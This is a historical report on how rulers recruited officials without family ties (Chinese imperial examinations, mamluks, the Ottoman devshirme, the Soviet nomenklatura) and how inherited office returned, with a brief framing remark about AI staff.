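# Recruiting officials without family ties: four historical systems and the prospect of AI staff

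## Why rulers have wanted officials without families

Several long-lived states chose or trained officials to be loyal to the ruler or the state rather than to their relatives. Chinese emperors picked officials by written examination, in a system that opened to most men in 622 and ended in 1905. From the ninth century, caliphs in Baghdad and later sultans in Cairo bought young foreigners as slaves, converted them to Islam and trained them as soldiers, called mamluks. Ottoman sultans took boys, mostly Christian, from among their own subjects to serve in the army and the palace, a levy known in Turkish as devshirme. In the Soviet Union, party committees kept lists, called the nomenklatura, of important posts and the people fit to fill them.

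All four systems practiced recruitment cut off from kinship, which aimed to fill offices with people who neither owed their posts to relatives nor could pass them on to relatives. In all four, officials eventually found ways to hand posts, status or wealth to their children, a pattern this report calls the return of inherited office. The Italian theorist Gaetano Mosca and the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama both thought the tendency behind it was close to permanent. AI systems that can do some of the work of officials, analysts or soldiers change the old question of how to separate office from family, because they have no parents, cousins or children.

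### The ruler's problem

A ruler cannot collect the taxes, judge the lawsuits and lead the armies alone, and anyone able to do these jobs well could also do them for someone else. A general who can beat the king's enemies could also march on the king. Relatives make this danger worse, because an official's brothers and in-laws are ready-made allies in a plot and can shelter him if it fails. Children give him a reason to want more than a salary, because he cannot pass his salary on to them.

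The idea appears as early as the fourth century BC, in Xenophon's *Cyropaedia*, a largely fictional life of the Persian king Cyrus. Cyrus has just taken Babylon, whose people hate him, and needs a bodyguard. He reasons that men are easiest to kill when they are eating, bathing or in bed, so he wants the most faithful people he can find around him then. He believes that a man who loves someone else more will not guard him well, and that men with children, congenial wives or sweethearts will love them most. He therefore picks eunuchs for every post of personal service, from the doorkeepers up. He rejects the worry that eunuchs are weak, arguing that gelded horses stop biting but still serve well in war.

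There are two separate arguments for choosing officials without families. The first is that a man without a family has nobody to love more than his master. The second is that a eunuch needs a powerful patron to protect him, since Cyrus reflects that everyone despises eunuchs and would cheat them at every chance. The second argument is much stronger because it does not require anyone to love the king.

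A ruler's own relatives can also be a threat. *Slave Soldiers and Islam* (Pipes, 1981) opens with a verse that Nizam al-Mulk, an eleventh-century minister of the Seljuk sultans, quoted in his book on government: "One obedient slave is better than three hundred sons". The poet explains that the sons want their father dead. Below the verse, Pipes prints an opposing saying from the Islamic tradition, that God debases whoever glorifies slaves.

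### Servants and barons

In the fourth chapter of *The Prince*, written around 1513, Niccolò Machiavelli makes the classic comparison between the Turkish sultan and the king of France (English translation in Fordham University's Medieval Sourcebook). In his account, the sultan is the only lord in his realm, and everyone else is his servant. He divides the country into districts and sends out administrators, whom he moves or replaces as he likes. The king of France is surrounded by lords from old families whose subjects love them, and he endangers himself if he interferes with their privileges.

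Machiavelli compares how France and the Ottoman state would fare against an invader. France is easy to enter, because some discontented baron will always help the invader, and hard to hold, because the surviving lords will lead one rising after another. The Ottoman state is hard to enter and easy to hold. It has no great lords who could invite an invader in. The sultan's ministers are hard to bribe because they are his slaves, and of little use once bribed because they have no followers to bring with them. But if the invader destroys the sultan's army and then his family, nobody is left to fear. Machiavelli uses this to explain why Persia did not rise against Alexander's successors after Alexander had beaten Darius.

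Ottoman evidence supports Machiavelli's description of the sultan's staff. *Rise of Indigenous Ottoman Viziers in the Sixteenth Century* (2025) cites the Ottoman historian Mustafa Âlî, who wrote near the end of the same century that the viziers and governors of his day came from Christian families and that born Muslims were largely shut out. But Machiavelli's argument concerns conquest from outside and gives no reason to think a sultan was safe from his own household. He recognized that danger in chapter 19, where he remarks that the sultan keeps thousands of infantry and cavalry around him and must stay on good terms with them, whatever the people want.

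Max Weber, the German sociologist, used the broader term "patrimonial rule" for the Turkish kind of government, in which a ruler governs through a personal staff as if the state were an extension of his household. The staff, who may be kinsmen, slaves, freedmen or favorites, obey the ruler personally, whereas modern officials obey rules. Weber thought a ruler's control over his staff depended largely on who owned the tools of government. A knight who brings his own horse and armor, or a count who lives on the fees of his own court, is hard to dismiss. Soldiers who eat from the ruler's storehouse are in a much weaker position. Officials may also turn their posts into something like private property, which Weber called "appropriation", and he saw that legal status does little to prevent it. The mamluks were formally slaves, yet they came to monopolize government as thoroughly as any feudal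 class. A ruler who needs men of literary training, as China's did, becomes less dependent on his household and nobles but more dependent on the educated.

Some rulers tried to prevent their officials from having heirs. The encyclopedia entry *Patrimonialism* (2022) describes celibacy and castration as ways to keep officials from having legitimate children who might build a rival house. Castration prevents an official from fathering any children, whereas a priest bound to celibacy can still father children, though they have no lawful claim.

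Orlando Patterson's *Slavery and Social Death* (1982) compares slavery across many societies and describes how enslavement severs family ties, which Patterson calls natal alienation. The slave loses all claims on and obligations to parents and other living relatives, as well as ancestors and descendants. The slave becomes a "genealogical isolate", with no recognized place in society except through the master.

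This break is a formal one, so it may not give a ruler all that Cyrus wanted. Patterson stresses that slaves in ancient and modern societies formed strong attachments to partners, children and one another, though no one in authority treated those attachments as binding. A master can abolish a slave's right to inherit but has much less control over whom the slave remembers or trusts. Patterson also takes from Hegel the idea that total domination can turn into dependence on the person dominated, which applies readily to a sultan surrounded by his own slave guards. Historians have since reassessed the whole idea in *On Human Bondage*, a collection that the University of Toronto describes as a critical re-examination. It includes cases from Han China to modern Brazil and ends with a reply by Patterson.

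### Four devices

Slavery is one of four methods rulers have used to weaken relatives' influence over officials. It is useful to distinguish the methods because they act on different things.

The most drastic method is to take recruits from their families, usually when they are young, and raise them elsewhere. This deprives them of allies and refuge, but they can still marry and start families of their own later unless the ruler also forbids that.

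A ruler can instead select officials by anonymous test. If the examiner does not know whose paper he is reading, a relative at court cannot help the candidate. But the candidate keeps his family, which may well have paid for his tutors and will expect something in return.

Posting officials away from home also leaves their families intact, but it moves the officials away from their land and from the relatives and old friends who could take advantage of their power. They then have fewer people to favor and fewer to call on for support.

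Finally, the ruler can make every post revocable, so that no official can leave his to an heir. The ruler can also move officials so often that they have no time to form local ties.

The four systems combined different methods. The mamluk and Ottoman systems relied mainly on removing recruits from their families, and the sultans also granted governorships they could revoke. Chinese emperors relied on examinations, distant postings and the power to dismiss. The Soviet party relied on the power to appoint, transfer and dismiss, and used political vetting where China used examinations. Because the Chinese and Soviet systems never removed people from their families, we can learn rather little about examinations from evidence that slave soldiers were loyal or treacherous.

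### When an official stays loyal

A simple condition helps to show what the devices do. An official stays loyal if

L ≥ pG + (1 − p)F

Here L is the value to him of staying loyal, p is the chance that a revolt succeeds, G is what he gains if it does, and F is what he is left with if it fails. The right-hand side is the average payoff of revolting, weighted by the odds. Relatives can affect all four terms. They raise p if they act as allies and F if they offer him refuge. Heirs raise G, because a throne is worth more to a man who can leave it to someone, but they can also raise L if the official already has an estate to leave them.

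The numbers below are invented. Success is worth 100 and failure, meaning execution, is worth 0.

| Official | L | p | Average payoff of revolt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landed baron | 60 | 0.40 | 40 | Loyal |
| Isolated servant | 20 | 0.05 | 5 | Loyal |
| Same servant, housed among armed comrades | 20 | 0.50 | 50 | Revolts |

The baron has a fair chance of revolting successfully, but he stays loyal because he is comfortable and has a lot to lose. The isolated servant has little to lose, but he stays loyal because a revolt would almost certainly fail. If he is housed in a barracks with a few thousand men in the same position, his chance of success rises and he revolts, even though nothing about his family has changed. With these numbers, the baron revolts once his chance of success passes 60 percent, and the servant revolts at 20 percent. Because servants have less to lose, a ruler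 who replaces barons with them is safe only while he can keep their chance of success low.

Blaydes and Chaney (2013), in *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise*, make the same point about real mamluks, drawing on the historian Patricia Crone. Because the foreign slave had a place in Muslim society only through the ruler, he was a superb instrument while he obeyed, but it was all the more disastrous if he stopped obeying.

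Small changes to the numbers can change who revolts. If the baron has a cousin across the border who will shelter him, failure is worth 40 instead of 0, and his average payoff from revolt rises to 64, so he revolts too. If the isolated servant learns that the ruler means to dismiss him next month, his L drops to 3, and even a 5 percent chance of success looks better than waiting. Revocable posts keep officials from becoming entrenched, but an official who expects to lose his post has very little reason to be loyal in the meantime.

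The condition treats officials as purely calculating, which most people are not. Faith, gratitude and years of schooling in the ruler's service can make officials value loyalty for its own sake. These influences raise L in the formula, and rulers spent heavily on them.

### Replaceable officials and able ones

Selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues developed to explain how leaders survive, suggests one way examinations could make officials more loyal without separating them from their families. The selectorate is the pool from which a ruler can draw supporters, and the winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. Suppose a ruler needs 100 supporters. If only 200 people are eligible, a supporter who helps a challenger to the throne has about an even chance of a place in the new coalition. If 10,000 are eligible, the chance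 is one in a hundred. By opening office to more people, examinations could make each supporter easier to replace and desertion less attractive.

The argument is weakest in assuming that a challenger, once in power, will drop the people who put him there and choose again from the whole pool. If he has to keep his early helpers, out of friendship or fear of them, a large pool protects the current ruler much less.

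The political scientist Scott Gehlbach credits Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin with the first formal model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a dictator has a vizier, or chief minister, whose competence is his ability to judge who is strong and who is weak. That ability also helps him tell when treason would benefit him.

Using the invented numbers above, suppose a plot has a 5 percent chance of success in nine years out of ten and a 35 percent chance in the tenth. A dull vizier cannot tell the years apart. He sees average odds of 8 percent every year and stays loyal, because his expected payoff of 8 is less than his L of 20. A shrewd vizier on the same salary waits for the tenth year and then plots. A dictator, especially a weak one, may therefore do better with the dull vizier, despite his bad advice.

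Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, derives a similar trade-off from a different model. The subordinate chooses how loyal to be, and his choice determines the dictator's odds of survival. That choice depends on what he could get elsewhere. A competent subordinate can expect the next ruler to want him too, so he has less reason to exert himself for the current one.

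Soldiers can also do nothing, an option the simple condition leaves out. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* argues that an army can betray a dictator by staging a coup or by declining to stop an uprising. Competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so they have little reason to fight for the old ruler, and a dictator may distrust them even when a coup is unlikely. They become reliable only when the rebels are radical enough to threaten everyone at the top. Cyrus's eunuchs were useful to him for a similar reason, since they could expect no mercy once he was gone.

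Any employee may shirk or steal, but a ruler's official may also try to take the ruler's place, a risk employers don't normally face. Gehlbach, with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, is working on a model of dictators and their right-hand men that includes this risk.

### Ruler tenure and regime durability

Whether recruiting officials without families worked depends on whether the aim was to keep one ruler in power or to preserve the system of rule. Ruler tenure is the number of years one ruler stays in power, and regime durability is how long a system of rule lasts, whoever is in charge. One can be long while the other is short. The mamluk sultanate in Cairo lasted from 1250 to 1517, and in that time its soldiers installed and removed dozens of sultans. Francisco Franco held power in Spain for more than 35 years, but his regime barely outlived him.

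The loyalty condition is about ruler tenure. A servant who revolts successfully may want to become sultan without wanting to abolish the sultanate, since his power comes from the system that bought and trained him. Machiavelli's claim about the Turk is closer to a claim about regime durability, though it covers only one kind of threat. Blaydes and Chaney were measuring ruler tenure when they found that kings in western Europe came to stay on the throne longer than rulers in the Muslim world. Individual reigns in Cairo could be short even though the sultanate lasted more than two and a half centuries.

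## China's examinations and the decline of inherited office, 622 to 1905

The Chinese examination system, or Keju, left officials' families intact but weakened their power to put members into office. This decline took roughly a thousand years, and historians still disagree about whether any emperor intended it.

### Nomination and pedigree before 622

Written tests for officials were much older than the Keju. Under the Han dynasty (202 BC to AD 220), officials nominated promising men from their districts, and the nominees sat an examination in the capital. The nominating officials came to rely on local notables, who met in something like social clubs and rated the young men of the area.

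War scattered these notables at the end of the Han, and the warlord Cao Cao needed another way to find staff. He picked members of leading clans who already served in his government and had them assess the men of their home districts. Around 220 his son turned this into the Nine-Rank system. Every three years an assessor called a rectifier graded each educated man in his locality from one to nine. The grade decided a man's first post and, in practice, how high he could rise. Rectifiers also had to hold a central office, which should have kept them under the ruler's control. But they came from the great landed families and gave high grades to men of their own class, who rose to positions where they could influence the choice of the next rectifiers.

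This system had decayed well before the Keju began, as Wang and Yang (2025) show in *The Political Economy of China's Imperial Examination System*. In the late fifth century the Northern Wei dynasty took direct control of the countryside and compensated the local aristocrats with government posts, which many of them obtained through the old examinations. Under the Northern Zhou (557 to 581) the rectifiers' role became ceremonial. In 607 an emperor of the Sui dynasty ordered officials of the fifth rank and above to nominate men for examination. In 622 Emperor Gaozu, who had founded the Tang dynasty four years earlier, issued a very similar order but added at the end that talented men whom nobody had nominated should nominate themselves.

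That line opened the examinations to most men, and no Tang source mentions any resistance or even debate. Silence in records this old is usually weak evidence, but it is stronger here because the historians who compiled them did not come from the aristocracy and had no reason to hide its complaints. They also reported bitter arguments over other Tang policies, such as the tax reform of 780.

At first, the examinations gave aristocrats little reason to complain. Many had left their ancestral districts for the capitals, where candidates had great advantages, and patronage still worked. When a local government chose a young man named Zhang Chujin for the examination, he offered his place to his brother. A powerful official, a former colleague of one of their relatives, intervened to put both brothers forward. The chronicler praised everyone involved and wrote as if the official's support had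 settled the result.

Gaozu's most likely motive was a shortage of staff. His predecessors had made the central government responsible for appointing local officials, civil war had just destroyed the Sui, and many educated men thought politics too dangerous. Two years later he even tried to bring back the rectifiers, but failed because the aristocrats no longer lived in the places they were supposed to assess. Under the first two Tang emperors, fewer than 22 percent of chief ministers had entered government through the Keju.

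### Design or accident

Yasheng Huang, a professor at MIT, sees much more purpose in the examinations. *The exam that broke society* (2023) describes the Keju as "designed to augment the state's own power and capabilities", and his book of the same year calls the opening of the examinations a calculated blow against the aristocracy. The historian Chen Yinke proposed a version of this idea in the 1940s. He credited Empress Wu, the only woman to rule China as emperor, who supposedly filled the government with examination graduates because the old families opposed her.

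Wang and Yang think this explains an early decision by a result that came later. The share of chief ministers who had come through the Keju rose to about a third in Wu's time, 62 percent between her fall in 705 and 755, and 85 percent in the ninth century. An aristocrat living early in this rise would have had trouble noticing it. Di Renjie, one of Wu's most famous ministers, had passed the examination, but he had also reportedly cleared 17,000 overdue legal cases in a year and defied an emperor to save an official from execution. Few people would have attributed his promotion to an essay he wrote as a young man. Of the period's 35 chief ministers with an examination background, 91 percent had some other merit recorded in the histories.

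Their evidence from tomb epitaphs is harder to reconcile with Huang's view. Among 3,640 Tang men, belonging to a prominent aristocratic branch had stopped predicting a good career by the generation born in the mid-seventh century. This decline began before passing the examination did much for a man's career, so the Keju can hardly have started it.

By the late eighth century, emperors were using the examinations to limit the advantages of high officials' sons. In 789 the emperor demoted an examiner for passing too many of them. Ninth-century emperors struck such sons from the lists of successful candidates or ordered them to retake the test. Under Emperor Wuzong in the 840s, the bias against them grew so strong that Du Mu, a famous poet and a chief minister's grandson, wrote a furious essay listing seventy great men of the past who had come from privileged homes. Wuzong himself thought his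 examiners had gone a bit too far. In 985 an emperor of the Song, the next major dynasty, revoked the degrees of three senior officials' relatives. He granted that they might have talent, but said people would suspect him of favoritism.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Clair Yang has also written with Huang, and in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation* Huang says that nobody knows who devised one of the system's cleverest features and that it probably evolved. The gradual account has the better evidence for 622. Under that account, the Keju is also a poor model for a ruler who wants quick change, since the aristocrats let it grow partly because they could not foresee where it would lead.

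The date chosen for the start of the examinations also affects statistical studies. In *Noble No More*, Chen, Fan and Huang (2023) followed 5,353 officials between 265 and 1644 and concluded that the examinations left elites more exposed to purges and shortened their lives, because no nobility remained to check the ruler. Wang and Yang object that the study treats 605 as the turning point, although only nominated men could sit the test then, and that it counts local administrators as commoners and central officials as aristocrats. Yasheng Huang told ChinaTalk almost the opposite, that ministers who fell out with the emperor had once faced execution but usually resigned in the examination era. Neither claim is well enough established to rely on.

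Examinations also did not stop a rising man from gaining powerful relatives by marriage. *Knowledge for Lineage* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,261 marriages between 618 and 755 and found that men from common and poor clans became more likely to marry into elite ones after Wu's rise to power in 674.

### Covered names and copied papers

Tang examiners knew whose work they were reading. Candidates circulated poems and essays in the capital beforehand, and examiners were free to take reputation into account. The Song dynasty (960 to 1279) forbade the practice and set up a procedure that later dynasties kept:

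1. The candidate handed in his paper, and officials covered his name.
2. Clerks copied out the whole paper, so that no examiner could recognize the handwriting.
3. The examiner marked the copy.

Bribery and cheating could bring demotion, flogging, exile or death.

Under the Ming (1368 to 1644), the procedure did not cover the last stage of the examinations, where examiners knew who the candidates were. A man who had qualified through local tests sat a provincial examination, then a metropolitan one in the capital, and finally a palace examination under the emperor's authority. Nobody failed the palace examination, but it ranked the new jinshi, as holders of the highest degree were called, and the ranking affected their first posts.

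Blind marking did not remove the advantage of regions with better schools. In 1397, in one of the first examinations of the Ming, all 51 successful candidates came from the south. The emperor, also a southerner, was furious. After an investigation he executed several high officials and banished others, then read the papers himself and passed another 61 men, all from the north. His successors divided jinshi places among northern, southern and central regions. A reform of 1712, under the Qing dynasty (1644 to 1911), tied each province's share of successes to the number of candidates it sent.

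The quotas kept some able southerners out of government, but they gave men from every region a reason to support the throne. They also made plots harder to organize, because officials from different regions had fewer shared ties. They might never have worked under the Tang, whose leading families clustered in the two capitals and would have lost the most. In VoxChina's *The Rise and Fall of Imperial China*, Yuhua Wang argues that the rebel Huang Chao, a salt merchant, physically destroyed this elite in the late ninth century. Wang and Yang reply that its hold on office had weakened before the killing, though they agree that the killing cleared the way for quotas.

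The syllabus narrowed over the same centuries. Tang candidates wrote poetry and prose, which left room for style and for the examiner's taste. The Ming dropped poetry, made one school of commentary on the Confucian classics compulsory, and required the "eight-legged essay", which had eight fixed sections and paired sentences throughout. Huang estimates that candidates had to master about 400,000 characters of the classics, and argues that memorizing them from early childhood trained boys in obedience. Wang and Yang suggest that a ruler who wanted to weaken official families might also prefer a rigid test of memory to a better test of ability, because it gave less of an advantage to a boy who had grown up hearing his father talk about government. They admit that they have no direct evidence that emperors reasoned this way, but the policies are consistent with this explanation.

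### The yin privilege

These precautions had limited effect while officials' sons could skip the examinations, as many did for centuries. The yin privilege let an official bring a son or other relative into office. Under the Tang, officials of the fifth rank and above held this privilege. In 1213, under the Song, 52.5 percent of administrative officials in the sixth to ninth ranks had still entered through yin, while 40.8 percent held the jinshi degree.

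Ming emperors gradually restricted the hereditary privilege called yin. Until 1467, a civil official in any of the top seven ranks could, after some years of good service, secure either office or a place at the imperial academy for one son or grandson. From 1467, only the top three ranks and men with noble titles kept this right. Their heirs also had to pass a qualifying test, which earned them a place at the academy instead of a post. By 1764, yin accounted for about 1 percent of local officials in the fourth to seventh ranks, and the examinations for 72.5 percent.

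Most of the rest, 22.4 percent, entered by purchase. The Qing government sold degrees and posts to raise money, and it sold more of them as its troubles grew. According to *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China*, the share of officials who had bought their way in reached nearly half by 1871, while the share who had qualified by examination fell by a quarter. Family advantage thus returned to Chinese office before the Keju ended, because a rich father who could no longer hand his son a post could buy him one.

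### Ministers and their sons

Wang and Yang tested whether all this weakened leading families' hold on office. They assembled records of about 74,000 jinshi from the tenth century onward and of 2,441 ministers, the highest officials under the emperor, from the second century BC to the end of the empire. They then looked for the ministers' fathers and sons.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
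| Ministers whose fathers had held office | 60 to 80% (7th century) | Under 20% (Qing) |
| Ministers with at least one son in office | About 49% (before 1200) | 5.6% (after the 16th century) |
| Percentage points that a jinshi degree added to a minister's son's chance of office | 24 (before the 14th century) | 58 (afterwards) |

The figure of 5.6 percent may be too low, because a son whose career is missing from the records counts as having had none, and the records of ordinary officials vary from one dynasty to another. The direction of change is more trustworthy than the figure. Wang and Yang repeated the count with only sons who became ministers themselves, for whom the lists are much more complete, and found the same decline. They also found it in ministers' own backgrounds when they counted any relative in the three older generations instead of fathers alone.

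The last row of the table best shows how the system worked. In the later period, a father's rank no longer let a minister's son bypass the examinations. The son did well if he had a degree but had poor prospects without one.

Having a father in office could still help a candidate within the examinations. Among men who had already won the jinshi degree, officials' sons had 108 percent higher odds of finishing in the top three of their year. The share who finished there was 2.14 percent for officials' sons and 1.38 percent for the rest, a difference of only 55 percent. Odds and percentages should nearly agree for an outcome this rare, so the gap between the two comparisons presumably comes from the regression's adjustments for period and for the population density of a candidate's home area. Over the centuries, the father's influence mostly declined, while being born in a rich, densely populated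 prefecture came to matter more.

### Wives as a measure of wealth

Huang and Yang (2022), in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, looked more closely at 12,752 Ming candidates. They measured political connections by the father's position. They had no tax returns or land registers, so they measured wealth by the number of wives, reasoning that only well-off households could support several. This measure is rough, since a man might also have had two wives because he remarried after the first died.

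At the provincial and metropolitan levels, family background had no detectable effect on candidates' results. At the palace examination, where examiners knew who the candidates were, those from richer families did worse. Huang and Yang interpret this as a deliberate choice by emperors to give the top places, and the careers that went with them, to men who had no land or money of their own to fall back on in a quarrel with the throne. If so, the Ming court's preference was a milder version of Cyrus's preference for eunuchs, since both favored men whose standing depended on their ruler.

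Rich men could have done worse at the last stage even under fair marking, if money had helped some weaker candidates get that far through better tutors or more attempts. Wang and Yang take their rankings of Ming jinshi from this dataset, so its candidates appear to be men who eventually passed. The lack of a wealth effect at the earlier levels counts against this explanation but does not rule it out, because the boys who never got that far are missing from the data too.

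Other studies suggest that the emperor had less control over the Ming palace examination. Zhang and Zheng (2023), in *Intergenerational mobility through inhabited meritocracy*, examined 12,427 men who passed between 1400 and 1580. They agree that the anonymous metropolitan examination mostly rewarded merit and that the palace examination penalized wealth, but find that the palace examination also favored men from families already serving in the bureaucracy. *Favoritism in Meritocracy* reports that candidates from the same prefecture or province as a grand secretary, one of the emperor's chief advisers, tended to place higher in the palace examination and were more likely to join the Hanlin Academy, which led to the best careers. The grand secretaries had little influence over the metropolitan examination. The palace examiners could see candidates' names, and their results reflected both the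 emperor's dislike of rich families and his ministers' favoritism.

### Fairness to commoners and turnover at the top

The historian Ping-ti Ho argued in 1962 that the examinations had effectively replaced family prestige as the main source of status in late imperial China, a thesis Shiue revisits in *Social Mobility in the Long Run*. Huang reports that Ho found more than half of the men who passed the provincial examination had no ancestor who had done so. Robert Hartwell and Robert Hymes countered in the 1980s that the system mostly reproduced an existing elite. The two sides disagree partly about which relatives to count. A man whose father and grandfather held no degree looks self-made if only direct ancestors are counted, but he may have had an uncle who paid for his tutor or a father-in-law who was a magistrate.

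Schooling is the strongest part of the objection. The historian Benjamin Elman stresses that the examinations required a command of classical Chinese that most peasants and artisans had no way to acquire. One estimate, from a single region, is that a family of five needed about 1.5 acres of land to put one son through the entry-level examination, and that 30 to 40 percent of households in the late Qing had that much. Clans sometimes paid to educate a clever boy from a poor branch, who then owed his career to the clan.

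In the ChinaTalk interview, Huang answers the skeptics by saying that examples of successful men from prominent families prove nothing, because the men may simply have been clever. That is a fair point, but it overlooks that a prominent family could pay for years of schooling that made its sons more able. Examiners would then reward that ability even with the candidates' names covered.

Wang and Yang reply more convincingly that emperors needed turnover among the top families rather than fairness, so that no family could count on keeping power from one generation to the next. They point out that even randomly reshuffling status would have achieved this. For commoners, they claim only that the Keju made chances more equal within a fairly broad elite and let in some of the wealthier people below it.

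A family could keep a large advantage in the examinations and still lose its hold on office. At the prefectural stage, about half of candidates passed in 1009 and only 1 in 200 in 1275. If a privileged upbringing tripled a boy's chance at the later rate, from 0.5 to 1.5 percent, and he made ten independent attempts, his chance of ever passing would be 1 − 0.985¹⁰, or about 14 percent, against 5 percent for everyone else. A commoner could reasonably call that unfair, but the privileged boy would still probably fail, whereas under the old yin rules his father could have secured his entry to office.

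Competition on this scale did more than honest marking to make high office hard to inherit. Around 1400, about 30,000 men were licensed to compete in the provincial examinations, or one person in 2,800. In 1700 there were 500,000, or one in 540. Printing made books cheaper and the state founded schools in every county, so more families could afford to try. A family that no longer held posts in the ministries could still remain powerful in its own county for generations, which is one reason emperors barred officials from serving in their home areas.

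### What happened when the examinations stopped

The Qing court abolished the Keju on 2 September 1905. Defeats by Western powers and Japan had persuaded many intellectuals that a syllabus without science or engineering was ruining the country. The government had planned to phase the examinations out over a decade, but Japan's victory over Russia, which Chinese officials credited to Japanese schools, convinced it not to wait. The dynasty fell just over six years later.

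Bai and Jia (2016), in *Elite Recruitment and Political Stability*, used the entry-level quotas to test whether the two events were connected. Each of 262 prefectures had a fixed number of places for men entering the gentry, the class of degree-holders with tax exemptions and other privileges. The government set the quotas in 1724 and revised them only once, around the time of a civil war in the mid-nineteenth century. Most were standard sizes, such as 8, 12, 15 or 20 places for a county. As a result, some prefectures had many more places per head than others, and people in those prefectures lost more when the examinations ended.

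Bai and Jia compared how revolutionary activity changed in prefectures with many places per head and in those with few. In its simplest form the calculation is

Effect = (H₂ − H₁) − (L₂ − L₁)

where H and L are the rates of revolutionary participation in high-quota and low-quota prefectures, and 1 and 2 stand for the periods before and after abolition. Subtracting the second change from the first removes anything that stirred up the whole country equally. For participation they used the home prefectures of 1,277 registered members of revolutionary groups between 1900 and 1906.

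In the 2015 draft of the study, Bai and Jia report that a one-standard-deviation increase in the logged quota per head, or roughly twice as many places, raised the probability that a prefecture produced revolutionaries after abolition by 7.7 percentage points, about 48 percent of the average probability. The same difference in quotas was associated with a 5-percentage-point higher probability of an early uprising in 1911, about a third of the average. High-quota prefectures had not been becoming more revolutionary before the examinations were abolished in September 1905. They had also been no more likely to join the Boxer Rebellion of 1899 to 1901, which suggests that they were not simply more rebellious places.

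Quotas might still have reflected something else, such as political connections that mattered more after 1905. Bai and Jia therefore also used the number of small rivers in a prefecture to predict its quota, and the result held. Prefectures with more small rivers usually had more counties, and each county had its own places, but there is no obvious reason why small rivers themselves would make people more likely to become revolutionaries in 1905.

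Timing is the weak point in Bai and Jia's evidence. Their membership data cover little more than a year after abolition, and the largest revolutionary group, the Chinese Revolutionary Alliance, was founded in Tokyo only weeks before it. One possible explanation is that the Alliance recruited among Chinese students in Japan, who came disproportionately from places with a strong examination tradition. Bai and Jia did find more revolutionaries from prefectures that sent more students abroad, but the link was no stronger after abolition than before, so it cannot account for the change.

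They conclude that the trouble came mainly from men who had hoped to join the elite and now could not. In the mid-Qing, at least two million men had registered for each round of the entry-level examination, competing for about 30,000 places. Nearly all of them failed, but they could try again, and their sons could try too. The Keju thus gave the dynasty some hold over people who held no office, a protection separate from the loyalty of its officials. The court gave up that hold in a day when it abolished the examinations.

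The schools that replaced the examinations favored wealthy families. The government awarded titles resembling the old degrees to men who had studied abroad. Many gentry sent their sons overseas to earn these titles, but most commoners could not afford to. Hu Hanmin, who became a leader of the Kuomintang, the nationalist party, later asked who would have followed the revolution if the court had kept the examinations.

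## Keeping Chinese officials away from home: the rule of avoidance and its limits

Officials chosen by examination still had relatives who could ask them for favors, so Chinese governments also sent them to work among strangers. The rule of avoidance banned officials from serving near their homes or alongside close relatives, and regular transfers kept them from forming lasting ties where they were posted.

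### The rule under the Qing

*Bureaucratic Constraints on Nepotism in the Ch'ing Period* (1960) describes the Qing rule of avoidance. An official in the provinces could not serve in his own province, in a province where he had temporarily lived, or in a neighboring province within 500 li (about 180 miles) of home. Some education officials could work in their own province, but not in their own prefecture. In Zhili, the province around Beijing, prefects and other senior officials could not govern an area where they owned land.

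The ban on working with relatives covered far more than fathers and sons. In a capital office, a man could not serve with his grandfather, uncles, nephews, brothers or cousins, his wife's father or brothers, or his children's parents-in-law. In the provinces he also had to avoid his old tutors, his examiners, and men who had sat the examinations in the same year as him. The examinations created debts and friendships that could work much like family ties. Sons of high officials could not become censors, who investigated other officials.

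County magistrates moved to a new post every three years, according to SamuraiWiki (2015), a volunteer-written encyclopedia and a weak source for what happened in practice. These moves left a magistrate little time to learn about the place he governed.

These rules did not stop one family from holding many posts, as long as its members worked apart. In 1741 the head of the Censorate accused Zhang Tingyu, one of the emperor's chief advisers, of dominating the government together with his relatives and the Yao family. The two families, both from Tongcheng county in Anhui province, supposedly held almost half the posts in the bureaucracy. That must have been an exaggeration, since the civil service had thousands of posts, but the court took the complaint seriously enough to stop Zhang from passing on his title of earl.

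Relatives may have mattered less once a man was in office. *Bureaucratic Constraints on Nepotism in the Ch'ing Period* reports that, in a sample of 572 Qing officials, family background affected who entered government more than how far they rose. But the sample came from collections of biographies, which leave out most of the men who did not advance.

### A magistrate and his staff

Xu Rijiu, who served a generation before the Qing took power, wrote an unusually frank account of his own career. According to a draft paper by Will (2011), *Expectant Officials in Provincial Capitals in the Nineteenth Century*, Xu passed the highest examination in 1610, spent two months observing the work of the censorate, and arrived in Shanghai three months later as its magistrate. Shanghai was already a rich county with a large tax quota, and this was Xu's first post. He had a hard time there and fell out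 with some of his superiors.

In 1613 the government sent Xu to Huguang, in central China, where he had no duties at first and spent his days drinking at the top of a pavilion. He then governed Jiangxia, the leading county of the provincial capital, for almost five years. He was an energetic magistrate, and by his own account the residents petitioned to keep him. One career cannot prove much, but Xu did far better in the county where he had time to learn the job.

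Under the Qing, provincial governors could appoint experienced men to the most important counties, such as Shanghai, so a beginner would not have started there. Koss finds in *Political Geography of Empire* that counties the government classed as routine had more first-time magistrates and usually smaller staffs.

A new magistrate in such a county often did not speak the local dialect, so he might need his clerks to explain what a witness had said. He had to collect taxes, judge lawsuits and keep order, but his education in the Confucian classics had taught him little about how to do any of this. The people who did know how had been there before him and stayed on after he left.

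Many of them were officials too junior for the rule of avoidance to cover. Brown (2025) points out in *Bureaucracy from the Bottom Up* that these local officials outnumbered the magistrates, often stayed in office longer, and knew the dialects and the local balance of power. Nanbu County in Sichuan had twelve officials in 1849, including a diviner, called the yin-yang officer, who chose dates for state rituals and building works and supervised the county's other fortune-tellers. Clerks, who handled the paperwork, and runners, who delivered summonses and made arrests, ranked below the officials and far outnumbered them.

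The government gave officials from outside the area extra pay to keep them honest, but did not do the same for local staff. In the eighteenth century a prefect, who supervised several counties, earned a basic salary of 62 to 105 taels of silver a year and could also receive more than 3,000 taels of "nourishing honesty silver". A yin-yang officer received neither and lived mainly on fees from the public and from the diviners he supervised. In 1903 an official in Sichuan complained that these officers were charging local diviners more than ten times the legal amount. Clerks and runners also lived largely on fees and had similar opportunities to overcharge.

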